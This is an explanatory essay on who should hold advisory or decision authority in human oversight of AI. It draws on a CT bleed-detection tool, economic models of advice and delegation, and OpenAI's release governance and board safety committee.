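# Who should hold authority over AI oversight in an organisation: advisers, operators and domain experts

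## The roles in AI oversight and the kinds of authority they can hold

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system and stepping in when its output or behaviour creates a risk. Organisations that build or use AI usually split this work among several people. A technical reviewer tests or examines the system and judges whether it is fit for use. An operator runs or watches the system while it works. A domain expert, such as a radiologist, a judge or a pharmacist, specialises in the field the system serves. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but an organisation still has to decide what each of these people may do. Some hold an advisory role, in which they inform or recommend and someone else decides. Others hold a decision right, the recognised power to settle a question for the organisation, and can approve a system, override it or switch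 it off.

### One tool seen from three positions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move a worrying scan up the reading queue. A radiologist still interprets the scan and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unneeded treatment.

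The radiologist is the domain expert here and sees one patient at a time: the images, the tool's markings on them, earlier scans and the clinical history. Throughout the shift, the radiologist sees each case in detail but learns little about how often the tool goes wrong. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports that in key studies under real clinical conditions, such tools caught 92 to 98.1 per cent of bleeds and correctly cleared 89.7 to 96 per cent of scans without one. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of scans with a bleed at roughly 5 per cent among outpatients at Stanford. Among 1,000 such scans, 50 of them with a bleed, a tool that catches 92 per cent of bleeds and clears 96 per cent of the other scans will flag 46 real bleeds and 38 scans that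 have none. Nearly half its alarms are false, although it performs well by the usual measures. A radiologist who has just dismissed three flags in a row cannot tell from those three whether the tool has deteriorated or is working as specified. False flags can also slow the radiologist down. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds for falsely flagged scans.

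The operator in a hospital is typically an imaging informatics or IT professional, who makes sure that scans reach the AI server and that results come back to the right screen. Gaube and colleagues use the word more loosely, and in their hiring example the operator is the hiring manager who reads the AI's scores. The hospital operator usually can't judge whether a particular flag is correct, but can notice within minutes that results have stopped arriving. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a commercial bleed detector. Seven of them wrote in optional comments that the detector's output sometimes came late or was missing when they needed it.

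Technical reviewers see the tool's results across many cases. In radiology, they include data scientists, who design the tests on local scans, and medical physicists, who check the quality of the images that go into the tool. They have test results before launch, and alert rates, error patterns and clusters of radiologists' overrides afterwards. Gaube and colleagues expect them to review the post-launch data weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a software update. Only people who see results across many cases can tell that the tool fails more often on one group of patients, or has begun to fail since a scanner's settings changed.

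Even this view depends on the radiologist, because somebody has to say which scans really showed a bleed. Fang and colleagues write that radiology AI commonly runs unmonitored once installed, and that any checks rely on labels that radiologists produce by hand afterwards, mostly on small samples. They tried to do without the labels by running five other models alongside the vendor's closed product and treating disagreement as a warning. On 2,919 scans, a commercial tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made 592 errors. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of them. On the other 138, nearly a quarter of the errors, all five made the same mistake, mostly on very faint bleeds or on features that look like blood. The models also disagreed with the tool 848 times when it was right, so a person still had to check the scans they flagged.

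### Monitoring, intervening and the three layers

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information exists and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs skill, willingness, permission and an action that is available in time. A technical reviewer who has an excellent dashboard but no permission to act can therefore monitor the system, but someone else has to intervene.

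*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines oversight more narrowly. It reserves the word "control" for operational measures that work in advance or in real time, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. On these definitions, a radiologist who corrects the tool's output before the report goes out exercises control, and a committee that audits last month's errors exercises oversight. The distinction is a useful reminder that an audit prevents nothing until someone changes the system. The wider definition works better for allocating authority, since it covers both the radiologist and the committee and allows a direct comparison of what each may do.

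Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs before they cause harm. For the CT tool, the reporting radiologists do this, and they may ignore, correct or override a flag and call for urgent help. Systemic oversight covers patterns across many cases. Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams and system designers carry it out, and they may narrow the tool's use, suspend it or demand retraining. Compliance oversight enforces regulation and contracts. The people and bodies responsible range from hospital compliance officers to national regulators, and they can restrict the tool or withdraw its certification. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance monitoring as a real-time activity in their main text, but in their CT example it runs on periodic audits and incident notices, which is surely more realistic.

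The layers do not match the three roles one to one. A senior radiologist, who is a domain expert, may work in the systemic layer one day and read scans in the real-time layer the next morning. Information also has to pass between layers. A radiologist who keeps dismissing flags on patients with calcified tissue can fix each report, but only people in the systemic layer can change the model, so the radiologist must escalate the concern, which means passing it upward by a set route.

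### Who proposes and who ratifies

Layers describe where oversight happens. They leave open how to divide a single decision, such as whether to buy the CT tool at all, and on that point the standard account comes from economics. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why large corporations, charities and partnerships survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences. They break a decision into four steps:

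- initiation, in which someone produces a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses the proposals that will go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries out the chosen proposal;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Initiation and implementation usually fall to the same people, because those people have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Fama and Jensen call the pair "decision management". Managers who will not bear the losses from a failure may favour projects that suit themselves. The remedy is to give ratification and monitoring, together called "decision control", to other people, so that no individual has exclusive management and control rights over the same decision. Auditors follow the same principle when they advise that an employee who sends out bills should not also receive or record the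 payments.

Radiology has adopted a version of this for AI. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a professional guideline that the College approved in 2026, a physician who wants a new tool should bring the request to a governance group, which oversees selection, local testing, monitoring and withdrawal. In its announcement, the College asked that the group include clinical, technical and compliance leaders. A requester who already sits on the group should take no part in reviewing or deciding on the request. The College's earlier draft kept the requester off the group altogether. The change makes it easier for a small practice to find enough qualified members, but it means that people have to judge a close colleague's proposal.

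Fama and Jensen make an exception to the separation of decision management and control when one or a few people have the relevant knowledge. They consider it efficient for those people to do both, provided that they also bear the results of the decision. They find the same pattern in professional partnerships, including medical ones, where small teams decide their own cases because they know the client, and shared liability gives the partners a reason to monitor one another. Reading a single scan is similar, since one radiologist forms a view, finalises it and signs. But the parallel is loose, because the worst consequence of a mistake falls on the patient.

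Fama and Jensen offer no evidence that separation catches more safety failures, because they reason from the forms of organisation that survive in competition and are concerned with money. They also use "monitoring" to mean measuring people's performance, whereas Gaube and colleagues use it to mean observing an AI system and its results. A hospital could track the CT tool's false alarms perfectly without ever checking whether the group that approved the tool had chosen well.

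### Seven powers, from being informed to permitting a restart

Involving a domain expert or a technical reviewer can mean anything from copying them on an email to giving them a veto. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of strength, with an example of each from the CT tool.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example with the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn of a decision or result | Radiologists receive notice that the vendor has updated the model |
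| Being consulted | Give a view before the decision | The governance group asks IT staff whether the servers can carry the load |
| Recommending, with a reply owed | Propose a course that the decision-maker must accept or reject with reasons | A medical physicist proposes excluding scans taken after brain surgery |
| Approving | Prevent an action by withholding consent | The governance group refuses to launch the tool until it passes a local test |
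| Overriding | Replace the AI's output with a human decision in one case | A radiologist reports no bleed on a flagged scan |
| Stopping | Halt the running system without asking permission first | The clinical lead suspends the tool for one type of scan |
| Permitting a restart | Decide that a halted system may run again | The governance group reviews the vendor's correction and reopens the tool |

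The first three entries are advisory and the remaining four are decision rights. A duty to reply doesn't change who makes the decision, but it creates a record of what the decision-maker knew and chose to accept. The College's guideline asks governance groups to keep a similar record by minuting their decisions and any risks they accept.

Someone can hold a power far down the table and lack those above it. The radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues had the final say on every scan, but this did not give them control over whether the AI tool stayed in use. Only 2 of the 65 said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, yet 21 felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it. Only 19 would have recommended keeping it, and one wrote, "Please remove AI completely." That radiologist could reject every flag the tool produced, but could only advise removing it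 in an anonymous survey comment. The survey recorded opinions, so it cannot show how often these radiologists overrode the tool.

Stopping a system is also easy to confuse with smaller acts. Gaube and colleagues let a reporting radiologist hide the tool's output, which protects that radiologist's reading but changes nothing for colleagues. The clinical lead and the systemic layer hold the power to suspend the tool. In their air traffic control example, people who work directly with the system hold that power, and controllers and supervisors may disable it themselves if it malfunctions. For the CT tool, Gaube and colleagues name who may suspend it pending an investigation but not who may switch it back on. The suspension may be short if that decision falls to whoever most wants the tool running.

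A chart of powers also shows only what people are entitled to do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information. A governance group that meets for an hour a month and reads only the data scientist's summary has formal authority over the CT tool, while the data scientist may have most of the real authority. A radiologist with an unquestioned right to override the tool can also have little real authority if forty scans are waiting and there is too little time to check its output.

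### Matching powers to decisions

The CT tool example suggests that the right way to divide these powers among the technical reviewer, the operator and the domain expert depends on the decision. A decision to release the tool into use affects every later patient and can normally wait some weeks, so there is time to combine test statistics with clinical judgement and to have someone other than the person who wants the tool approve it. It is still unclear whether the radiologists should only have a say in the approval or be able to veto it.

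A decision about a single medical scan has to be made within minutes. The information that matters most is in the image and the patient's history, an error affects one patient, and a committee could add little before the report is due. The case for letting the domain expert override the AI therefore seems strong, but it assumes that the expert will use that authority well under pressure, which is a question for experiments.

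Emergencies change the balance again. Suppose that a software update late on a Saturday makes the tool clear every scan it receives. The operator may be the first to see the alert rate fall to zero but the least able to tell whether the night is simply quiet. A patient could die while the operator waits for the governance group, whereas a needless halt would mean some hours of reading scans without assistance, which the College's guideline already requires the tool's users to be able to do. In air traffic control, a halt is safe only if a backup system is ready, because aircraft in flight cannot pause while someone investigates. The decision to restart is slower in both settings, and the person best placed to halt the system need not be the one who restarts it.

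## Why advice loses information and what delegation costs

Whether radiologists should only advise on the CT tool or hold a decision right over it is an example of a problem economists have modelled since the early 1980s, in which one person has the knowledge and another has the formal authority. If the person with authority asks for advice, some of the knowledge gets lost. If that person delegates the decision to the expert, the outcome will partly follow the expert's own preferences.

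### How a small disagreement makes advice vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of expert advice. To apply it to the CT tool, suppose that a governance group must choose how tightly to restrict the tool, from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (withdrawal). The best level for the hospital, θ, depends on how the tool behaves on local scans. The radiologist knows θ, while the group knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The group wants to choose θ, and its loss is the squared difference between its choice and θ. The radiologist wants θ + b, where b is a fixed bias that both sides know. This bias might arise because false flags take up the radiologist's reading time.

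If b = 0.1, θ = 0.5 and the group believes whatever it hears, the radiologist will report 0.6 and get a decision of 0.6. If the group learns to subtract 0.1 from every report, the radiologist will report 0.7. No system of exact reports stays reliable, because a slight exaggeration moves the decision slightly closer to what the expert wants.

Coarse messages can still be credible, because any exaggeration then moves the decision by a large step and may overshoot what the adviser wants. With b = 0.1, the radiologist can credibly say "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The group responds with the middle of the range it has heard, 0.15 or 0.65. A radiologist who sees θ = 0.2 would like 0.3. Saying "low" misses that by 0.15 and saying "high" misses it by 0.35, so the radiologist does better by answering honestly. The boundary is at 0.3 because a radiologist who sees that value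 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from either response, and is therefore indifferent between them.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the expert always reveals only which interval θ lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in one of the original proofs and repaired it, and the theorem stands. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, shows that each interval in this case is 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the intervals are 0.3 and 0.7 long. A warning from someone with a reputation for caution is therefore vaguest at the top of the scale, where the tool most needs restricting and detail would be most useful.

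Because the lengths have to add up to 1, N distinguishable messages are possible only if 2bN(N−1) is less than 1. The group's expected loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is the loss if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. Both sides do best with the largest possible N, so the formula with that N gives the loss when advice works as well as it can. They are not guaranteed to reach that outcome, because there is always another equilibrium in which the group ignores the radiologist and the radiologist has no reason to say anything useful.

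The vagueness also depends on θ being continuous. If θ could only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, a radiologist with a bias below ⅛ would report it truthfully, because even the smallest lie would move the decision further from the one the radiologist prefers than the truth would. An organisation therefore has a reason to ask its advisers to choose among a few well-separated options instead of giving a score out of 100.

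### Advice and delegation in numbers

If the group delegates, the radiologist always chooses θ + b and the group's loss is b². With b = 0.1, advice can carry at most two messages, and the group's loss is 0.031. Delegation reduces that to 0.010, so the group does better by giving up control. With b = 0.3, advice can't carry even two messages, so the group can only choose 0.5. Its loss is then 0.083, slightly less than the 0.090 under delegation.

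In this model, delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information. With two messages, the loss from advice is b² plus 1/48, compared with b² from delegation. More messages are possible only at smaller biases, where the loss from delegation is even lower. Advice stops being informative at b = 0.25, but the group should still delegate up to about b = 0.289, because a decision with a known slant is better than one made with no information. Delegation's relative advantage is greatest when the two sides nearly agree. At b = 0.01, advice can carry seven messages and its loss is 0.0033, which is 33 times the 0.0001 from delegation. As the bias shrinks, the loss from advice falls roughly in proportion to it, while the loss from delegation falls with its square.

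In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) concluded that a decider should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decider's uncertainty. He also found cases in which the decider should hand control to an intermediary. The same arithmetic shows when such a compromise helps. In the table, the capped radiologist decides freely up to a ceiling of 1−b, and the intermediary is a senior colleague with half the radiologist's bias, who listens to the radiologist and then decides.

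| Arrangement | Group's loss, b = 0.1 | Group's loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Group decides with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Radiologist advises the group | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Radiologist decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Radiologist decides up to a cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Radiologist advises an intermediary, who decides | 0.018 | 0.066 |

Neither compromise makes much difference to the case for delegation at the small bias, but at the large bias both work better than advice or full delegation, and the cap works best. A cap could, for example, let the radiologist suspend the tool for one type of scan but not remove it from the hospital.

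Dessein concluded that a decider who delegates but keeps a veto usually ends up worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because the veto makes the expert's decision a proposal again. The radiologist has to consider what the group will accept and adjusts proposals to fit, so some of the detail is lost. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this conclusion. In its model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if it deters the agent from proposing poor projects that the agent would otherwise carry out, provided that such projects are likely enough.

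Both results concern a veto held by the less-informed side, such as a hospital board that can block its radiologists or an executive who can block a technical reviewer. They are not an argument against giving the radiologist or the reviewer a veto over a launch, because in that case the person who blocks may know more about the danger than the person who proposes.

Many oversight decisions offer two options, such as launching a tool or not, rather than a scale. *Accept or Reject* finds that when the decider has no information of their own, informative advice on such a decision leads to the same outcome as delegation. An adviser who wants the launch recommends it in every case where they would have launched the tool themselves. The decider does best to follow that advice as long as launching is the right choice in enough of those cases. If the adviser is more biased, more bad projects go through,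 whether the adviser or the decider makes the final decision. So a board that relies wholly on one adviser for a yes-or-no decision gains little from keeping the formal authority.

### Why an expert who can be overruled investigates less

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert already knows the answer, whereas real reviewers have to work to find it. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed the model so that gathering information takes effort, and found that the expert then passes on everything they learn. In his model, information is lost earlier, when the expert decides how much to gather.

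Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority, also modelled how authority affects that choice. A superior and an expert both investigate a set of possible projects, and each learns either which project is best or nothing. The superior learns which is best with probability E, and the expert with a probability that rises with the expert's effort. With probability β, their interests agree and they prefer the same project. The expert gets a benefit of 1 if the project they prefer is chosen.

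Suppose first that the superior holds the authority. A superior who is informed picks their own favourite option. The expert's work affects the decision only when the superior has learned nothing and approves whatever the expert proposes. The return to the expert's effort is therefore proportional to 1−E, the probability that the superior is uninformed.

If the expert has the authority instead, the expert's work makes a difference unless the superior would have suggested the project the expert wanted anyway. The return on that work is 1−Eβ. With E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it is 0.4 without authority and 0.7 with it. The real gap is wider, because a superior who can't overrule the expert has less reason to investigate. If E fell to 0.4 after the handover, the expert's return would rise to 0.8.

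Extra effort doesn't by itself make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the expert becomes informed with probability 0.4 as an adviser and 0.7 as the decider, and the superior's favourite project is worth 1 to the organisation. If the expert's favourite is worth 0.5 on average, keeping authority yields 0.68 and delegating yields 0.53, before subtracting the effort the superior spends investigating. The expert works harder under delegation, but often on a project worth less to the organisation. If the expert's favourite is worth 0.9, the figures become 0.74 and 0.81, so delegating is better. The extra effort is therefore a reason to give authority to experts whose choices the organisation would mostly accept, but only a weak reason to give it to anyone else.

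Authority also affects what experts share before anyone has investigated. An expert may have a lead that would make the superior's search easier, such as a suspicion that the CT tool fails on scans from one machine. Aghion and Tirole show that an expert who can be overruled gains from sharing the lead only if β exceeds the expert's own chance of becoming informed. Otherwise, a better-informed superior mainly overrules the expert more often. In their basic model, an expert who can't be overruled always gains from sharing the lead, because the superior's findings can then only help.

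A superior can restore some of the expert's initiative without giving up formal authority. They can let the expert act first and make the action hard to reverse, so that they step in when the harm is large and leave small disagreements alone. They can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior can benefit from supervising more people than they can properly watch, because an overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere. This overload encourages the expert, but it is a risk in an oversight function because the expert's proposals may go unchecked.

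### When experts should stay advisers

A large bias is the clearest reason to limit an expert to an advisory role, as the case of b = 0.3 shows. The size of the bias depends on the decision as well as the person. A vendor's engineer may have little bias about which scans to use for a test, but a large bias about whether the tool passed it.

Authority can also distort what the expert chooses to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who can investigate what would suit the expert, what would suit the decider, or some of each. Under delegation, the expert investigates only what would suit the expert. If an adviser does the same, the decider discounts the advice, so the adviser has a reason to gather information that is useful to both. Where this incentive is strong enough, advice beats delegation. This result runs against Aghion and Tirole's, but both can hold because Aghion and Tirole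 studied how hard the expert works rather than what the expert investigates.

Decisions that have to fit together are harder to delegate. Suppose three hospitals share the CT tool and a pool of radiologists. The lead radiologist at each site knows which alert threshold suits the local scanners, but if each site sets its own, anyone who covers all three has to remember what a flag means at each one. The more it matters that the sites match, the stronger the case for making one person responsible for all of them. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies have traditionally kept decisions that affect other divisions at the centre and delegated matters such as purchasing, although they offer this as a rough match between their theory and experience, not as a test of the theory.

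*Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that, when decisions are linked, sharing control with an expert improves communication if the two activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. It worsens communication if one activity can replace the other. Labelling scans and auditing the tool's errors are probably complements, so a hospital could let radiologists control the labelling and expect franker advice about the audit. A second human reading of each scan may be a substitute for the tool, in which case sharing control would worsen communication.

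Sometimes no single expert knows enough. The data scientist, the radiologist and the IT staff each see only part of how the CT tool performs. If the hospital delegates to any one of them, the other two become that person's advisers and the problem of vague advice recurs. A vote among all three is not obviously better. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) compares committees that decide by majority vote with those in which a leader decides after open discussion. Committees with a leader often made better decisions, because members had less to gain from arguing for their own proposals.

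A decider who keeps the authority can also learn more from advisers by asking them to compare options instead of rating each one. Wolitzky describes a seller who knows what two goods are worth to a buyer and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The seller's praise for either good tells the buyer nothing, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the buyer hears only that comparison, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. Similarly, if a radiologist always wants more money spent on fixing the tool, the decider may not believe what the radiologist says about how serious a fault is, but could still believe a judgement about which of two faults is worse. This works only if the adviser doesn't care which one the decider picks. Wolitzky doubts that advisers would stay honest if they had even a slight preference.

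### What the models leave out

These models measure "bias" as distance from what the decider wants, which assumes that the decider's interests are the ones that count. In AI oversight, the decider is often a company or a hospital, while patients or the public bear the harm. Suppose that patients would want exactly the restrictions that the radiologist wants, so the radiologist is biased only relative to the hospital. With b = 0.1, delegation then causes the patients no loss. Keeping the radiologist as an adviser gives them a loss of 0.041, which is the group's own loss of 0.031 plus 0.010 because the group prefers lighter restrictions. The case for giving the radiologist a decision right is then stronger than a calculation based on the hospital's preferences suggests. It is weaker if the radiologist's preference reflects convenience or fear of a lawsuit.

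Of everything on this list, evidence that others can check changes the problem most. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can only talk. If the expert can prove what they know, the decider can also learn from their silence. A vendor that can prove a low miss rate will do so, so buyers suspect any vendor that publishes nothing, which gives vendors with middling results a reason to publish too. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of this kind, in which people may withhold but not lie, from models of unsupported talk. Test logs and labelled scans bring an AI reviewer's advice closer to the first kind. This works only if the decider knows that the evidence exists and has someone who can read it.

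Crawford and Sobel's model also assumes that the expert is never mistaken, and Aghion and Tirole's assumes that the expert is either fully informed or aware of knowing nothing. Real experts can be confidently wrong. If the radiologist with b = 0.1 also unknowingly overestimates the need for restrictions by 0.2, delegation makes the hospital's restrictions 0.3 too high wherever the scale extends that far, and the loss there is 0.09 instead of 0.01. A decider with independent test results could catch the error. But Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that a decider's own information can make the expert's advice less informative, which offsets at least part of the benefit of having a second source.

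An adviser and a decision-maker also usually deal with each other more than once, so an adviser who exaggerates can lose credibility. If a radiologist calls an update dangerous and nothing goes wrong, the decision-maker will discount her next warning. Crawford and Sobel's model covers a single exchange and leaves out this penalty, so it probably overstates how much information is lost when colleagues can check each other's record. The model may fit rare and severe risks better, since a false alarm about something that seldom happens is hard to tell from a true one.

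Laboratory evidence on advice supports the same conclusion. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which 466 people at the University of Amsterdam played managers and workers. Each manager was responsible for the choice between three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in three of the situations, but their preferences were opposed in the fourth. The experimenters set the chance of this conflict at 25, 40 or 60 per cent. Managers could keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, or delegate it and, if they wished, rule out some of the projects.

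Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they admitted it or declined to advise in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on how likely conflict was. Even so, their messages carried more information than the simplest equilibrium predictions implied. With a 60 per cent chance of conflict, the predicted result was that messages would reveal nothing, but the link between situation and message was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting managers can make it worthwhile for everyone to keep using mostly honest language.

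Managers kept the decision in 63 to 71 per cent of choices. In sessions where the only alternative was to delegate without limits, they kept it in 85 per cent of choices at the middle level of conflict and 94 per cent at the highest. This was not clearly a mistake, because when the experimenters imposed each arrangement in turn, advice earned managers significantly more than delegation at the middle level of conflict, and there was no significant difference at the other two levels. Dessein's result assumes a constant bias that both sides know, whereas these managers could not tell whether there was a conflict at all, so the experiment does not test his result directly. Their position is arguably closer to that of an executive who hears a warning from a safety team, and there the theory no longer gives a clear ranking of the arrangements.

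Superiors may also be reluctant to delegate because they enjoy making decisions for their own sake. In Dessein and Holden's (2021) model, such superiors keep decisions they should hand over, and the problem is worst at the top of the hierarchy. The fact that most organisations keep their experts in advisory roles is therefore poor evidence that this arrangement is better.

### Applying the models to AI

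An AI system can alter the balance between superior and expert just by informing the superior, which raises E in Aghion and Tirole's terms. Suppose a dashboard raises a manager's chance of being informed from 0.6 to 0.9, with β still at 0.5. The return to effort falls from 0.4 to 0.1 for an adviser, but only from 0.7 to 0.55 for an expert with authority. The loss of effort may not matter if the dashboard is as good as the expert. But if it misses the kind of failure that only a specialist would look for, the organisation will have discouraged the one person likely to find it.

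Handing decisions to the AI itself raises a similar problem. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises a model in which a firm divides authority between a human and an AI. In this model, the firm may keep a decision with the human even where the AI performs better, because people who no longer decide put less effort into their own judgement. The paper also reviews 120 papers on people working with AI and related technology, of which only 14 contain direct evidence on the allocation of decision authority. The review covers workplaces in general, but it suggests that researchers have tested little of this theory where AI is in use.

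Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated, and adjusts the weight as evidence about the AI accumulates. If the AI recommends putting 80 per cent of a fund into shares and the validated process recommends 40, a weight of 0.25 gives 50 per cent. The AI's stated confidence does not count as proof that it deserves more weight.

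Dixon compared this adaptive rule with five simpler ones in simulations. The adaptive rule did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that fell back at once towards the validated process did better. The simulations scored every rule on the objective that the adaptive rule was built to pursue, which favoured it. The method also requires a decision that can fall between the AI's recommendation and the validated process's. An investment fund can move a quarter of the way towards an AI's recommendation, but a radiologist has to report either a bleed or no bleed.

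## Safety reviewers at AI developers and who decides on release

The decision to release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is close to the yes-or-no decision in the theory of advice. The technical reviewers who test the model know most about its dangers, but an executive usually has the formal authority to launch it. The large developers have published documents on how they divide responsibility for this decision. Sworn testimony also describes how the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used its powers.

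### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

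Evaluators begin with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Their results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attack testing by human experts or a laboratory study. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this, how well they work and how much risk remains. After reading both reports, the group can recommend the launch, request more testing or propose stronger safeguards.

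The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. It may decide without the group's recommendation, so the group can't delay a launch by withholding it and, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay relies on the people who receive that advice for a second term.

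The group has more power over the steps that come before the launch decision. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, settles whether an ambiguous model falls under the framework, and can demand a deep dive. These powers could give it considerable authority in practice, because once it has found that a model is at the High threshold, leadership can't skip the safeguards without departing from a rule that OpenAI has published. Leadership could probably overrule the finding, since the framework gives it "all final decisions", but it would then have to reject a technical judgement as well as a recommendation.

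Domain experts are further from the decision because they advise a group that itself only advises. The group may ask a biologist or a security specialist for an independent opinion on the evidence, which it considers along with other information. OpenAI planned another advisory body in December 2025, a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its in-house evaluators, the Preparedness team, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

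OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, let employees request a summary of it (with limits for highly sensitive information), and publish its own reasoning for major launches. The framework does not require leadership to say where it departed from the group's advice, so readers of a published launch report would find it hard to tell whether leadership had followed a unanimous recommendation or overruled the group.

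### The board committee's powers and how it has used them

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, sits above leadership. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The Preparedness Framework, which followed two months later, describes weaker powers. The committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but reversal helps only if the board learns of the problem in time.

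OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's authority. The operating business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this with conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviews each condition. The committee is now part of the nonprofit, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can require measures up to and including halting a release. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

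OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained what counts as a "safety and security" action. If the term covers only releases, the committee has no say over how the company trains and tests a model before release. If it also covers training, the committee is one of the most powerful oversight bodies in the industry.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

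Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a written policy because he was under oath and described particular events, but it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. His account, as Not For Private Gain reports it, doesn't explain when or why the delays happened. A request for an extra week of testing and a refusal to release a dangerous model would each count as one formal request. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. The informal delays may be more informative, because a committee that can make a launch wait for answers has some power to stop it, even if it never votes against one.

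Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity to do this well. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grant-making and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. All of its ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who run companies that are OpenAI customers. The conditions set a deadline of late October 2026 for appointing a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had not named one when the campaign published its report.

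OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the point about staff directly. The closest thing to a reply is trial testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research, and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable account of where the researchers work, but it doesn't explain how directors with other jobs can check those researchers' conclusions.

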